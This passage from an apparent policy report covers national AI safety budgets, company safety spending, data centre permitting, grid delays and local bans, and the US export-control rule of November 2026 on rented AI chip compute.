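Among governments, Britain publishes the largest budget for an institute of this kind. Its AI Security Institute received £240 million in the 2025 Spending Review, according to Civil Service World's *Spending Review*. Spending reviews set budgets for several years at once, so the institute gets £60 million a year if the money covers four years, or £80 million if it covers three (roughly $80 to $100 million at $1.30 to the pound). The institute has more than 100 technical staff and has tested over 30 advanced models, according to DSIT, the science department that used to house it.

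The British government added £120 million in October 2026. The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* doesn't give the period this sum covers. If the money were spread over three years and added to the higher estimate, the institute would receive about £120 million a year, a sixth of what Coefficient Giving expects to commit in 2026.

Press coverage of the October package can make British safety spending look several times larger than it is. HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) presents protection against threats alongside support for British AI firms. Professional Security's *Budget comments* (2026) lists £140 million for the Sovereign AI Unit, which backs British AI companies, £165 million for biosecurity, £130 million for cyber defence and £40 million for a unit that will investigate AI agents that go rogue. Without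 the company support, the security items total £455 million. The AI Security Institute accounts for 26 percent of that, or 35 percent together with the rogue-agent unit, if that unit counts as safety work. The biosecurity laboratory will use AI to detect and track biological threats, not test whether AI systems are safe.

Computer Weekly reported that ministers moved the institute to the Office for the Prime Minister and Cabinet in July 2026. The science ministry's total will therefore drop even if safety research is not cut, so anyone tracking these sums through official accounts has to account for the move.

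Elsewhere the published amounts are much smaller. Canada launched its institute in November 2024 with C$50 million over five years, or C$10 million a year. Australia set aside A$29.9 million for the institute it announced in late 2025. The American institute, now called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), could spend up to $10 million in 2024. It also works with AI Forge, a programme of two other federal agencies that offers American universities about $1.5 million each for a year's research on controlling and understanding AI. The Canadian, Australian and CAISI figures all date from before 2026, and one large increase could change the ranking of the countries behind Britain.

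Other countries often have no separate budget line to compare. Japan, South Korea and Singapore placed their institutes inside a public IT agency, a state electronics laboratory and a university, respectively. France and India built theirs as networks of existing bodies. The European Union's AI Office had about 125 staff in 2025, but much of their work is applying the EU's AI law. Kenya joined the international network of institutes in 2024, before it had an institute of its own. In all these cases, the host's ordinary budget may pay for safety research not labelled as such, so a blank in the table doesn't mean zero.

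The same caution applies even more to China. Its counterpart to the institutes, the China AI Safety and Development Association, started in February 2025 as a link between existing universities and research centres, whose own budgets presumably pay for most of the work. No public total exists for those budgets or for spending on the safety teams of Chinese AI companies. Foreign foundations seem to add little, since only Astralis, of the funders Manifund profiles, mentions work in China. A global total that leaves out Chinese spending may therefore be too low by an amount nobody can currently estimate.

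### Spending inside the companies

The largest unknown may be how much AI developers spend on their own safety research. They employ safety researchers, own the strongest models and have far more chips than any institute, but their published accounts don't separate safety from other research. If 1% of OpenAI's $5 billion research compute bill for 2024 went to safety, that would be $50 million, more than the Survival and Flourishing Fund gave to all its causes in 2025.

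Company promises aren't enough to show how much goes to safety research. In July 2023 OpenAI said it would devote 20 percent of the computing power it had secured by then to a team called Superalignment over four years. It dissolved the team ten months later. Outsiders can't tell from this how much computing power the researchers received, or how much similar work other teams continued.

Companies also support outside researchers. These amounts are public, and most are small. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, set up a fund of just over $10 million in 2023, paid out most of it by the end of 2025 and has announced no new recipients in 2026. Mercor, which supplies training data to AI companies, has pledged $5 million for applicants in the United States or Britain.

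The bigger announcements mostly offer tools, services or credits instead of cash, and often for purposes other than safety research. In September 2026, OpenAI pledged $1 billion for AI tools, training and technical help against cyberattacks, with priority for American operators of essential services, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI commits US$1 billion to cyberdefence effort amid AI safety scrutiny* (2026). This protects hospitals or power grids from attackers but doesn't fund research on the models. OpenAI and Anthropic have also offered Britain's biosecurity programme up to £200 million in credits for using their models, more than the £165 million the government is putting in, as Eastern Eye's *UK to spend £100m on AI biosecurity lab amid rising threat concerns* reports. But a company can value credits at the price it charges customers while paying only for the computing, so adding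 credits to cash overstates the gift.

Nvidia's pledge to Britain in October 2026 is the largest company contribution clearly linked to safety research. Nvidia promised computing power valued at $250 million over five years, or $50 million a year, for research on the safety and security of AI agents. Researchers will use chips in Britain through British cloud companies that are Nvidia partners. Most of the computing power is for the wider British research community, with a share for laboratories at Oxford, University College London and Imperial College London. Some of these laboratories' work is close to ordinary AI development, such as Oxford's research on systems that keep learning and adapting.

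How much computing power the pledge buys depends on prices that Nvidia and the cloud companies have yet to agree. At the $1.95 per H100e-hour that Anthropic paid for rented chips in 2024, $50 million would keep about 2,900 H100s running all year, and at twice that price, half as many. Even the lower number would be a lot of computing power for academics. The pledge's annual value is about half of the AI Security Institute's yearly budget before the October increase, or somewhat more. Nvidia may recover part of the cost, because the pledge brings customers to companies that buy its chips.

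Manifund leaves the pledge out of its table of funders. If the pledge should be counted by country at all, its funder is American and its recipient and workplace are British, the reverse of the British institute paying staff in California.

### The account by country

| Country | Foundations there, expected 2026 | Government safety research | Company contributions to outsiders |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
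| United States | $1.3bn to $1.4bn | CAISI: up to $10m in 2024; AI Forge: about $1.5m per award | Mercor: $5m, shared with the UK |
| United Kingdom | $120m to $300m, including Astralis (shared with Sweden) | £240m over three or four years, plus £120m with no stated period | Nvidia compute: $50m a year for five years |
| Switzerland | $30m to $100m | not known | not known |
| Germany | about $10m | not known | not known |
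| Canada | not known | C$50m over five years | not known |
| Australia | not known | A$29.9m | not known |
| European Union | see member states | AI Office: about 125 staff, not all on safety | not known |
| France, India, Japan, Singapore, South Korea | not known | inside the budgets of host bodies | not known |
| Kenya | not known | no institute when it joined the network in 2024 | not known |
| China | not known | no public total | not known |

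The table counts foundation and government money under the funder's country, and company money under the recipient's. Adding across a row would mix single-year commitments with multi-year budgets, and cash with computing power. The table also leaves out what companies spend in-house. Since the leading American laboratories do most of their work in the United States, including that spending would probably raise the American share further.

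The same money can also appear in several rows of the funder table. Britain's Alignment Project, a £27 million fund run by the AI Security Institute, includes contributions from partners such as the Canadian institute, the American foundation Schmidt Sciences, and Anthropic. An analyst who counts the full £27 million as British and then adds Canada's and Schmidt's budgets has counted part of it twice. Recipients' announcements can lead to the same error. *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026) lists Coefficient Giving, Schmidt Sciences and the Survival and Flourishing Fund among FAR.AI's backers, and all three already have rows in the table. The $30 million can go in a list of recipients, but adding it to the funder table would count those three funders' contributions twice.

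Some recipients also pass money on. Coefficient Giving supports BlueDot, which gives grants to individuals, and Resolution's award includes a small budget for grants to others. Any double counting from this has little effect on the funder table's total. Even if every dollar that BlueDot, Manifund and the Transformative AI Fund expect to give came from larger funders in the table, removing it would cut the total by $23 million, or about 1 percent. Longview could cause more double counting, because it recommends grants that its clients pay for, and a client could also appear elsewhere in the table.

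Adjusting for overlap can't fix weaknesses in the individual records. *Announcing Trace* introduced a public database with $2.8 billion of AI safety funding in August 2026, and by 1 November the database held $3.5 billion. Some of the extra $0.7 billion is new giving, but the team is also still adding old grants, so the increase doesn't measure growth in funding. Manifund's *Trace* (2026) warns that AI assigns most of the labels for what a grant is for, and that the database uses guesses for funders that don't report. Such guesses can differ widely. Manifund's estimate for the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund is $25 million for 2026 in Trace and $40 million in the bulletin.

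## Electricity, permits and land

The most basic obstacle to putting chips in more countries is that they need buildings with a great deal of electricity. A developer has to find a site, then get permits, then power. At each step, a landowner, town council, regulator or grid operator can delay or stop the project.

### The site and its permits

Land is a small part of the cost of a data centre. *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026), a report for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, estimates that a 100-megawatt site takes up at most 250 acres. At the average American price for data centre land, that costs about $61 million, or 1 percent of the investment. Plots with a power supply sell for far more, but buyers are mostly paying for the power.

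Permission to build is harder to get than land. American towns control it through zoning, the local rules on what can be built where. In November 2026, voters in Wilmington, Ohio, rejected four zoning changes that would have allowed data centres on particular plots. About 80 percent voted against each one, according to WOWO's *Ohio voters reject data center projects in all 18 communities*.

Governments also screen foreign investors. The United States does this through its Committee on Foreign Investment, and the European Union, Australia, Canada and Japan have similar procedures. Phillips-Robins and colleagues worry that these reviews slow joint projects between allies, and they propose a shared fast track. A foreign company that can't own a site can often still use one, as OpenAI plans to do at Stargate UAE in Abu Dhabi. Limits on ownership may therefore affect who controls the chips more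 than whether a country gets them.

Some authorities issue environmental permits very quickly. In January 2025 the Texas regulator took eleven days to approve ten gas turbines for OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene. In Indiana, a large Amazon and Anthropic site received its air-pollution permit during construction, and nearly 500 megawatts were running within eighteen months. Some developers avoid the wait by buying sites from specialist firms that already have the permits. France has similarly identified sites where land permitting is complete, and four more near power stations where a grid connection is available almost immediately.

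Many sites also need water for cooling. WRI, an environmental research organisation, reports that AI data centres in the United States could need up to 32 billion gallons a year by 2028, as much as 360,000 households use indoors. Two-thirds of the data centres built or in development since 2022 are in water-stressed areas. In South Carolina, residents near an overdrawn aquifer asked for limits on data centres' groundwater use. Omaar and Pasricha (2026), in *Five Concerns About AI Data Centers, and What to Do About Them*, argue that volume alone is a poor measure of harm, because harm also depends on where the water comes from and whether it is returned. That is a good reason to regulate by location, though it doesn't help people who live above an aquifer that is already being depleted.

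### Waiting for the grid

A data centre has to apply for power from the grid. Engineers study whether existing lines and substations can carry the extra load, and if they can't, the applicant waits until more are built. PJM, the grid operator for Chicago and much of the Midwest and East Coast, currently carries out three full studies in its process.

Expanding the electricity supply takes years almost everywhere. In the United States, connecting a new power source to the grid took five years on average in 2023, compared with less than two in the early 2000s. In North America, large transformers, which change the voltage between long-distance lines and users, take more than two years to arrive and sometimes five. New lines also need a route across other people's land. Interstate lines in India typically take 30 to 36 months, and disputes over rights of way often add years. A South Korean line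 from the east coast to the capital region, originally due in 2019, is eight years behind schedule.

The table lists the Carnegie estimates of time to power alongside the connection queues that Phillips-Robins and colleagues collected from the International Energy Agency and local reports.

| Place | Time to power in the Carnegie model | Reported wait for a grid connection |
| --- | --- | --- |
| United Arab Emirates | 22 months | not listed |
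| United States | 24 months | 1–3 years; up to 7 in Northern Virginia |
| United Kingdom | 34 months | 5–7 years |
| South Korea | 40 months | not listed |
| Germany | 42 months | up to 7 years |
| Netherlands | not modelled | up to 10 years |
| Japan (Kanto, the Tokyo region) | not modelled | more than 5 years |
| Spain | not modelled | 3–5 years |
| Malaysia, Italy | not modelled | under 3 years |

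The model's times are shorter than the queues because they average the time for developers who wait for a grid connection with the time for those who generate power on site, usually with gas turbines, until the connection arrives. American projects in Epoch AI's database took 25 months on average the first way and 13 the second. Phillips-Robins and colleagues added five months to each, since queues have lengthened and the database may favour fast projects. This gives 30 and 18 months, which average to the 24 in the table.

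Large turbines for on-site power now take two to three years or more to arrive, and the manufacturer GE Vernova has sold out through 2028. Turbines also pollute the air nearby, cost more to run than a grid connection, and are hard to scale to sites that need several gigawatts.

The estimates for other countries rest on less evidence. India's 39-month figure for grid power relies heavily on two projects by one company, Colt, in Mumbai and Chennai. The estimates also count time only from when a project has its main permits or when the developer announces it, so they leave out early work on land and planning. Colt took six years to go from buying the land in Mumbai to starting a 100-megawatt data centre. If the countries with slow grids are also slow to grant land permits, the true gaps between countries are wider than the table shows.

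Grid connection queues can exaggerate the electricity shortage. Developers file speculative requests, or the same request in several places, and Omaar and Pasricha warn that popular figures on data centre demand include these. People in the industry told Phillips-Robins and colleagues that developers drop two-thirds of requests when they have to pay for them. In May 2026, very large users in New York were waiting for more than 12 gigawatts. If the same proportion held there, about 4 gigawatts would remain.

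### What a delay costs

The Carnegie model estimates the cost of these waiting times. It covers a 100-megawatt data centre on a new site over twelve years in each of ten countries: Australia, Canada, Finland, France, Germany, India, South Korea, the United Arab Emirates (UAE), the United Kingdom and the United States. The data centre uses Nvidia GB200 chips and belongs to a large technology company that pays for it out of its own profits.

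The company earns $10 an hour for each GB200, with the chips busy 70 percent of the time. Rental prices fall as newer chips come out, and the company replaces its chips every four years. Its costs are the servers, the building and its cooling, electricity, maintenance, staff and each country's taxes. The site takes a year to reach full capacity after it opens. Phillips-Robins and colleagues add a final resale value of eight times average yearly operating earnings, then discount everything at 6 percent a year after inflation. This gives an American site a life-cycle value of about $10 billion.

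| Change to the American site | Loss of value |
| --- | --- |
| 18-month delay | $877 million |
| One-year delay | $543 million |
| Electricity price doubles | $441 million |
| Six-month delay | $353 million |
| State tax breaks end | $338 million |
| Three-month delay | $178 million |
| Moderate server tariffs (20 percent on servers assembled in Taiwan, buyers bearing 60 percent of it) | $172 million |
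| No immediate tax write-off for equipment | $61 million |
| Hot climate instead of a cool one | $60 million |

Electricity prices matter less than one might expect, since power costs less than 5 percent of revenue in the model's American case. Delay matters more because it pushes all the profits into the future. The size of the loss follows almost directly from the discount rate:

1 − 1/1.06 ≈ 5.7 percent

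In the model, a one-year delay causes a loss of about 5.5 percent, but a company that pays 12 percent for its capital would lose nearly 11 percent. The estimate accounts only for discounting, so it leaves out what an AI developer loses when a rival trains a better AI model first.

Germany is 18 months slower than the United States, and closing the gap would be worth about $877 million for a site like this one, or almost 9 percent of its value. This estimate is for an American site, and German costs would change it somewhat. In the model, 5 percent more revenue raises a site's value by about 8.5 percent, so the delay costs about as much as a 5 percent tax on everything the site earns.

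That is a small wedge. In the two-country example at the start, even a 24 percent tax lowered total output by less than 1 percent. A small wedge can still decide where companies build, because chips can serve distant customers well and developers have little reason to accept even a slightly worse return. So slow grid connections could drive many data centres out of Germany while reducing the world's AI output much less. But a ten-year queue, as in the Netherlands, would destroy 44 percent of a site's value at a 6 percent discount rate, and few developers would wait.

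The country rankings are sensitive to small changes. The UAE ranks first, 3.5 percent ahead of the United States, and Germany ranks last. If American projects took a year longer, the United States would fall from second to fifth, behind the UAE, Finland, Canada and India. If India built a year faster, it would rise from fifth to second. Most of the UAE's advantage over the United States comes from taxes and other costs, since building two months faster is worth a little over 1 percent, judging by the cost of a three-month delay.

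The assumption that a site earns the same in every country is more doubtful. Phillips-Robins and colleagues checked it against cloud prices for an older generation of chips. Prices in most countries were within 10 percent of each other, but South Korean prices were 23 percent higher. If a Korean site could charge that much more, the extra revenue would outweigh its 16-month lag several times over.

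### War risk in the Gulf

The UAE's first place also depends on peace. During the 2026 war between the United States and Iran, an Iranian drone struck an Amazon data centre in the region, and Iran's military publicly threatened Stargate UAE. The fighting disrupted the ports of Jebel Ali and Fujairah, where building materials arrive.

Phillips-Robins and colleagues modelled the damage from a short war and a long one. In the short war, construction takes six months longer, everything except the computing equipment costs 10 percent more to build, and insurance costs 0.5 percent of the investment each year. An Emirati site is then worth 1.7 percent less than an American one. In the long war, the delay is one year, the cost increase is 20 percent, and insurance costs 1 percent a year. The UAE then drops to sixth place, 7.8 percent behind the United States.

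Insurance and building costs cause much of this damage. An 18-month delay on its own would only push the UAE down to fourth. The assumed insurance cost may also be too low. After the fighting began, one estimate put war cover in the Gulf at 5 percent of the insured value, and insurers offered less cover than before. If that was the annual price and it lasted, even the long-war scenario would understate the cost. Phillips-Robins and colleagues call their war estimates highly uncertain, and they published them in June 2026, when there was little data on the war's effects.

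### What residents gain and lose

In the United States, residents near proposed sites have become a bigger obstacle than they were a year ago. Mother Jones' *Midterm rout for data centers* (2026) reports that the complaints organisers heard before the November elections were mostly about electricity bills, water and air pollution. Some campaigners trace the movement to the fight over Elon Musk's xAI site in Memphis, and also say that companies choose Black neighbourhoods and that residents have no real say.

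Alvarez, Argente and colleagues (2026), in *Data Centers and Local Economies in the Age of AI*, measured how data centres affected about 3,100 American counties between 1995 and 2020. Companies tend to build data centres in places that are growing anyway, so simply comparing counties with and without them would be misleading. In the May version of the paper, the economists therefore used only the growth in data centres that they could predict from older facts about each county and from foreign trends. They combined each county's distance from the long-distance fibre network with the growth of data centres in China, and its 1980 share of the country's urban college population with their growth in the rest of the world.

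The table shows the effect of one unit of growth, roughly a 2.7-fold increase in data centre revenue for a county that already had some. The last column compares counties only with others in the same state.

| Outcome by 2020 | All counties | Within the same state |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Employment | +3.9% | +2.6%, not significant |
| Data-processing jobs | +29% | +25% |
| Income reported for tax | +8.2% | +6.7% |
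| House prices (relative to 1995) | +18% | +14% |
| Electricity price (paper's units) | +0.009 | +0.001, not significant |

The income gains and the rise in house prices appear in both columns. Higher house prices help owners and hurt renters, so some residents lose even in a county that gains overall. Construction jobs fade after the building phase. The review *Environmental and Economic Implications of Artificial Intelligence Data Centers* (2026) also finds that long-run job creation is modest for the money invested.

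The estimated rise in electricity prices is probably about 0.9 cents per kilowatt-hour, or some 8 percent of the 2020 price, although it looks like 0.9 percent. The paper's average price change over the 25 years is only 0.038, while American electricity prices rose by about half, so the units are probably dollars per kilowatt-hour. The effect disappears within states, perhaps because data centres don't raise prices and states with many of them had rising prices for other reasons. Or data centres may raise prices for everyone in the state, so that neighbouring counties show no difference.

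In a later version that predicts growth differently, Alvarez and colleagues again find more jobs, higher incomes and higher house prices. They also find that withdrawals from public water supplies rise, and that the effect on electricity prices appears only later. Neither version can show how a gigawatt AI campus affects a county, because the data in the May version end in 2020, before anyone had built one.

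Omaar and Pasricha argue that market rules explain much of data centres' effect on electricity bills. In some regions utilities pay power plants a reservation fee based on forecast demand, so households can pay for data centres that don't exist yet. Elsewhere utilities pay only for the electricity they receive, and the same growth in demand raises prices less. If they are right, residents in regions with reservation fees have a real grievance, but a ban on building is an indirect way to fix it.

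### Bans, and faster permits

New York introduced the first statewide pause on large data centres on 14 July 2026, according to Reuters' *New York becomes the first state to impose a data center moratorium* (2026). For up to a year, the state's environment department won't issue discretionary permits for data centres that use 50 megawatts or more, unless the application was already complete. A stricter bill, with a 20-megawatt threshold, passed the legislature in June and was on its way to the governor on 2 December, according to Dalban's *New York Lawmakers Say the State’s Data Center Moratorium Doesn’t Go Far* (2026). Maine's governor vetoed a similar freeze in April, and a federal bill by Senator Bernie Sanders would stop data centre construction nationwide until Congress passes AI safeguards.

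Local restrictions are far more common. Brookings counted more than 100 communities with a moratorium. On 3 November, voters in ten states chose limits or new requirements in 40 of 41 local measures, according to the National Law Review's *Data Centers on the Ballot*. The usual cap was 25 megawatts, enough for about 30,000 H100e at the efficiency of SpaceX's Colossus 2. That is a quarter of the size of the site in the Carnegie model. One Kansas measure imposes a ten-year ban on data centres that use more than 100,000 gallons of water a day, according to The New Republic's *10 States With Data Centers on the Ballot All Voted to Ban* (2026).

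Some bans on data centres are dropped or replaced. Hood County in Texas dropped its planned ban after a state senator threatened legal action and said the county had no authority to impose one, according to KBIA's *Temporarily banning data centers draws interest from some state, local officials* (2026). Mondaq's *Using Temporary Pauses To Develop Permanent Regulation* notes that developers have also gone to court, and that several places have since withdrawn or replaced their bans. State law often protects projects that already have final approval. Bans can also benefit the owners of existing data centres, who face less new competition and may be able to charge higher rents.

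So far, the American bans have probably moved more data centres than they have prevented. The operator Digital Realty told Reuters that New York's pause would push investment out of the state. Construction can also move across national borders. When Singapore stopped approving new data centres between 2019 and 2022, much of the construction moved to Johor in neighbouring Malaysia.

While towns restrict building, federal regulators are trying to speed up connections. In June 2026 the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) ordered six regional grid operators to defend or change their rules for very large electricity users. Holland & Knight's *RTOs/ISOs Answer FERC's Large-Load Orders* (2026) compares the proposals all six have filed, which differ on who pays for upgrades and whether a project must bring its own power. PJM's plan would replace its three studies with a quick screening and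 a single full study, and consider new data centres and new power plants together within 12 months. PJM wouldn't start taking applications until late November 2027, according to The Vanguard USA's *PJM Files Fast Energization Plan for Large Loads at FERC*.

State authority limits what federal regulators can approve, however. PJM also wanted to be able to cut off large users first in an emergency if they had no matching new power plants. FERC rejected most of that plan in October because it intruded on state authority and appeared discriminatory (Howland, 2026, *FERC rejects most of PJM's large load interconnection plan*). States now have to decide whether homes or data centres lose power first, and until they do, residents can reasonably fear that it could be their homes.

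Governments in Europe and Asia have concentrated on faster approvals. Britain is setting up AI Growth Zones and Australia has a national plan, both meant to prioritise projects that meet certain conditions. Finland processes permits in parallel. India has announced a twenty-year tax holiday for foreign operators, which Phillips-Robins and colleagues think will probably cost more than faster approvals would. Construction of the EU's subsidised "gigafactories" had not started more than a year after the EU announced them.

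The Carnegie figures suggest that fast permits and local consent can be compatible. A six-month delay costs the model site $353 million, and losing typical state tax breaks costs $338 million. A developer that gave up the tax breaks in return for opening six months sooner would come out slightly ahead, and the state could spend the extra tax revenue on nearby residents. In Straight Arrow's *What satellite images of the night sky say about the economic impact*, Michael Hicks, an economist at Ball State University, says residents could be significantly better off if a data centre paid its full property taxes and the cost of new power and water infrastructure, and shielded nearby homes from noise and emissions.

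Data centres can also help the grid by using less power at peak times. The International Energy Agency estimates that if they cut their demand for 1 percent of the year, the United States and the EU could connect 110 gigawatts more. Conditions like these target the harm directly, whereas a 25-megawatt cap treats a site with its own solar power and batteries the same as one that runs on gas turbines.

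Such bargains may be unreliable. Nobody knows yet whether the British and Australian fast lanes will save time, and some residents object to how officials make the decision as much as to the terms. In Piqua, Ohio, city commissioners approved a Meta data centre in November 2025. A year later voters recalled three of them, including the mayor, and banned data centres from the city by two to one. Campaigners now want a state constitutional amendment on the 2027 ballot that would set a 25-megawatt limit on data centres throughout Ohio.

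## Chip export licences

Buying the fastest chips for a data centre may require a licence from the American government, even when a factory in Taiwan makes the chips and a Malaysian company buys them. This is because American export law covers foreign-made chips that depend on American technology. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issues the licences.

BIS first restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022. A year later it closed gaps in the technical limits and extended the licence requirement to more countries. The Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 would have added country quotas, but the Trump administration never enforced it. In April 2025 BIS restricted the H20, a slower chip Nvidia had designed for China, but it reversed that decision in July. Since January 2026 it has considered licence applications for somewhat faster chips, and in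 November 2026 it extended the controls to rented computing power.

### From chip to licence

An exporter has to check the chip, the destination, the buyer's parent company and the use, for example when shipping 1,000 of Nvidia's B300 chips to a data centre in Johor, Malaysia.

According to Mondaq's *BIS Strengthens Export Controls Targeting China's Acquisition Of Semiconductor Equipment* (2023), the 2023 limits cover chips with a total processing performance (TPP) of 4,800 or more. Nvidia's B300 has a TPP of about 54,000. Slower chips can also need a licence if their performance density (TPP divided by the chip's area) is high enough. A chip with a TPP of 4,000 and an area of 500 square millimetres has a density of 8, above the limit of 5.92 for chips with a TPP of at least 1,600. Without this test, a buyer could get the same computing power by ordering more, smaller chips.

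The density test replaced a test of how fast chips exchange data. *Where the Chips Fall*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, notes that manufacturers could understate that speed or sell chips whose speed the buyer could adjust later.

A controlled chip's destination determines whether it needs a licence and how likely BIS is to grant one. The licensing rules after the November 2026 changes are as follows.

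| Destination | Licence needed? | How BIS decides |
| --- | --- | --- |
| China, Macau and 21 other countries under an American arms embargo, such as Russia and Iran | Yes | Presumption of denial; case by case for some slower chips going to China or Macau |
| Other countries on the older control list, such as Saudi Arabia and Vietnam | Yes | Presumption of approval |
| United Arab Emirates (UAE) | Yes, except for deals that involve only preapproved entities | Presumption of approval |
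| Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand, Brazil | Yes, except for recipients with an American parent, if the supplier reports the sale | Case by case |
| Most other countries, such as Germany and Japan | Not because of the destination | Not applicable |

The slower chips that China may get are those with a total processing performance (TPP) below 21,000 and a memory speed below 6,500 gigabytes a second. Nvidia's H200 has a TPP of about 15,800. AMD's MI325X, at 20,919, is less than half a percent under the limit, while Nvidia's newer B200 exceeds it at 36,000. Applicants must also meet the conditions in BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026).

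Since November 2023, BIS has required a licence for chips going to any company that is headquartered, or whose ultimate parent is headquartered, in China, Macau or an embargoed country, even if the buyer itself is located elsewhere. Sales to a Chinese company's German subsidiary therefore need a licence and face a presumption of denial, while sales to a German company need no licence. Companies began to doubt whether the requirement still applied when the Trump administration dropped the Diffusion Rule, which had moved it to another part of the regulations. BIS has since confirmed that it does, according to Crowell & Moring's *BIS confirms advanced chip license requirements extend to D5* (2026).

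A Malaysian buyer needs a licence for the Johor shipment, but an American buyer doesn't if the supplier reports the sale. A buyer with a Chinese parent company will probably be refused a licence. Even an American buyer needs one if the supplier knows the data centre will rent 223 or more of the B300s to Chinese companies, because that exceeds the new limit on rented compute.

### The rule of November 2026

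Until November 2026, Chinese companies could rent chips abroad that they couldn't buy. NPR's *U.S. tightens controls on remote access to AI technology amid Nvidia fallout* (2026) reports that the Trump administration had resisted further controls on foreign access. On 12 November, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, resigned amid allegations about his relationship with a former executive of Megaspeed, a Singapore company that runs data centres in Malaysia. Megaspeed is under criminal investigation in the United States over possible chip diversion, which it denies.

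BIS released the new rule four days later. In its press release, BIS (2026) attributed the text to the Treasury and the National Security Council. In *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), WilmerHale takes this as evidence that agencies disagreed about issuing the rule. The rule took effect on 19 November, and BIS is accepting comments until 19 January 2027.

Anyone supplying controlled chips to a data centre outside the United States now needs a licence if they know that the data centre gives, or will give, covered companies more than 12 million TPP of compute. Covered companies are those with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China, Macau or an embargoed country.

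The threshold of 12 million TPP equals about 750 H100s, at roughly 16,000 TPP each. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) uses the more exact score of 15,832 and gets 758 H100s, or 95 standard servers. Four racks of B300s would also exceed the threshold. An installation of this size is small by AI standards. Its computing equipment would need less than a megawatt, and renting 750 H100s would cost about $13 million a year at the price Anthropic paid in 2024. The Diffusion Rule would have let a customer buy 26.9 million TPP a year without a licence, more than twice the new threshold.

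BIS counts what all covered customers together receive from a data centre. Ten Chinese start-ups renting 80 H100s each in the same building would put its operator over the limit. BIS also adds up linked data centres, meaning sites that share work and data over a network, so an operator can't avoid the limit by dividing customers between them. But a Chinese company could apparently rent 700 H100s from each of several unconnected operators without taking any of them over the limit. Chips scattered like this are hard to use for training one large model, though they could still run finished models for customers.

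The count also includes indirect access. If an Indonesian software company rents chips to train a model for a Chinese company, that compute counts as Chinese. Suppliers therefore have to collect evidence of how a data centre checks its customers, including who owns or controls them. If the operator refuses or can't provide enough information, BIS presumes that the supplier knows of a prohibited use until the supplier resolves the problem.

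An operator may also need a licence if its customers change. For example, one that bought its chips for European clients and then rents more than 12 million TPP to Chinese clients needs a licence, even if it had no part in importing the chips. No licence is needed if the compute serves only recommender systems, such as those that rank products in an online shop, and the supplier notifies BIS. A&O Shearman's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026) notes that systems that generate text, images, audio, video or software don't qualify for this exemption.

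Data centres that were already supplying "significant" compute to covered companies have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence. BIS hasn't defined "significant", though A&O Shearman thinks it probably means more than 12 million TPP. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) quotes the penalty for missing the deadline as "future export restrictions".

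BIS added the licence requirement for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil because it sees a high risk that chips sent there will end up in China. The American exemption depends on monthly reports listing the parties, chip models and quantities, and the first were due on 1 December. Shipments on their way on 19 November can proceed under the old rules if they arrive by 21 December, as Dechert's *New AI Export Controls* (2026) explains. BIS can add more countries.

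American companies are exempt only from the new country licence. Oracle can supply its campus on the Indonesian island of Batam without one, but would still need permission to rent more than 12 million TPP there to Chinese companies. Before the rule was published, The Information reported that American operators would escape this limit if they blocked users in embargoed countries, according to The Tech Portal's *After Nvidia turmoil, US starts policing who can log in* (2026). WilmerHale found no such exception in the published rule.

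The UAE faces looser rules. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) explains that deals involving only preapproved entities need no destination licence, and BIS presumes it will approve the others. This follows a separate easing for the UAE in July 2026. A data centre in Abu Dhabi still comes under the worldwide limit if it rents chips to Chinese companies.

The biggest gap in the rule is compute located in the United States. A chip in a Texas data centre has never left the country, so National Law Review concludes that the limit doesn't apply to compute rented there. Since most of the world's AI compute is in the United States, Chinese companies could in principle replace the compute they lose in Malaysia by renting from an American site.

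### Whether BIS may control rented computing

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 gives BIS power over the export, re-export and transfer within a foreign country of goods, software and technology. A customer who rents a chip in Malaysia receives the results of calculations but none of these things. BIS reached this conclusion in a 2009 opinion and repeated it in 2014, according to Legal 500's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule On Remote Access To Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). Export Law Blog's *BIS Considers Imposing Export Controls on Remote Access*, written before the rule, therefore argued that controlling remote access would abandon a long-standing policy rather than close a loophole.

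BIS also supported a bill, the Remote Access Security Act, that would give it the power explicitly. The House of Representatives passed the bill by 369 votes to 22 in January 2026 (Crowell & Moring, *House passes Remote Access Security Act*, 2026), but it has not become law. Opponents can ask why BIS wanted a new statute if the old one was enough. *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)*, published by IAPS, a policy institute that favours the bill, argues that BIS needs the clearer authority. It also recommends widening the Senate text, which currently covers customers who rent bare machines but not those who train models on a managed platform.

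BIS regulates the rental service indirectly, by requiring the supplier of the hardware to get a licence based on how the chip will be used at its destination. BIS has long restricted goods in this way when they would contribute to missiles or chemical weapons, so its argument is reasonable for a new sale, but it is weaker for chips that a foreign company already owns. If an operator in Johor accepts a Chinese customer, BIS treats the change of use as a "transfer", even though the operator doesn't ship or hand over any equipment.

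The 90-day deadline has a similar weakness, because WilmerHale could not find a prohibition that an existing operator would break by ignoring it. Operators may still comply, since a cloud company that needs new Nvidia chips every few years can't easily risk its future supplies to keep a few customers.

BIS also says that some of the rentals have been illegal since 2023. The older headquarters rule covers exports "for an entity" based in China, and BIS now interprets this to include a data centre where a Chinese company uses more than half of the compute. It advises companies that broke the rule under this interpretation to report themselves. Morrison Foerster calls these claims about past projects contestable, and companies could fairly object that BIS's published opinions suggested the opposite.

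A court would not have to accept BIS's interpretation. Until 2024, American judges usually deferred to an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear law. Moloney (2025), in *BIS Meets Loper Bright*, explains that the Supreme Court now requires judges to interpret such laws themselves, which makes agencies that rely on broad terms such as "national security" more open to challenge.

### How many chips reach China anyway

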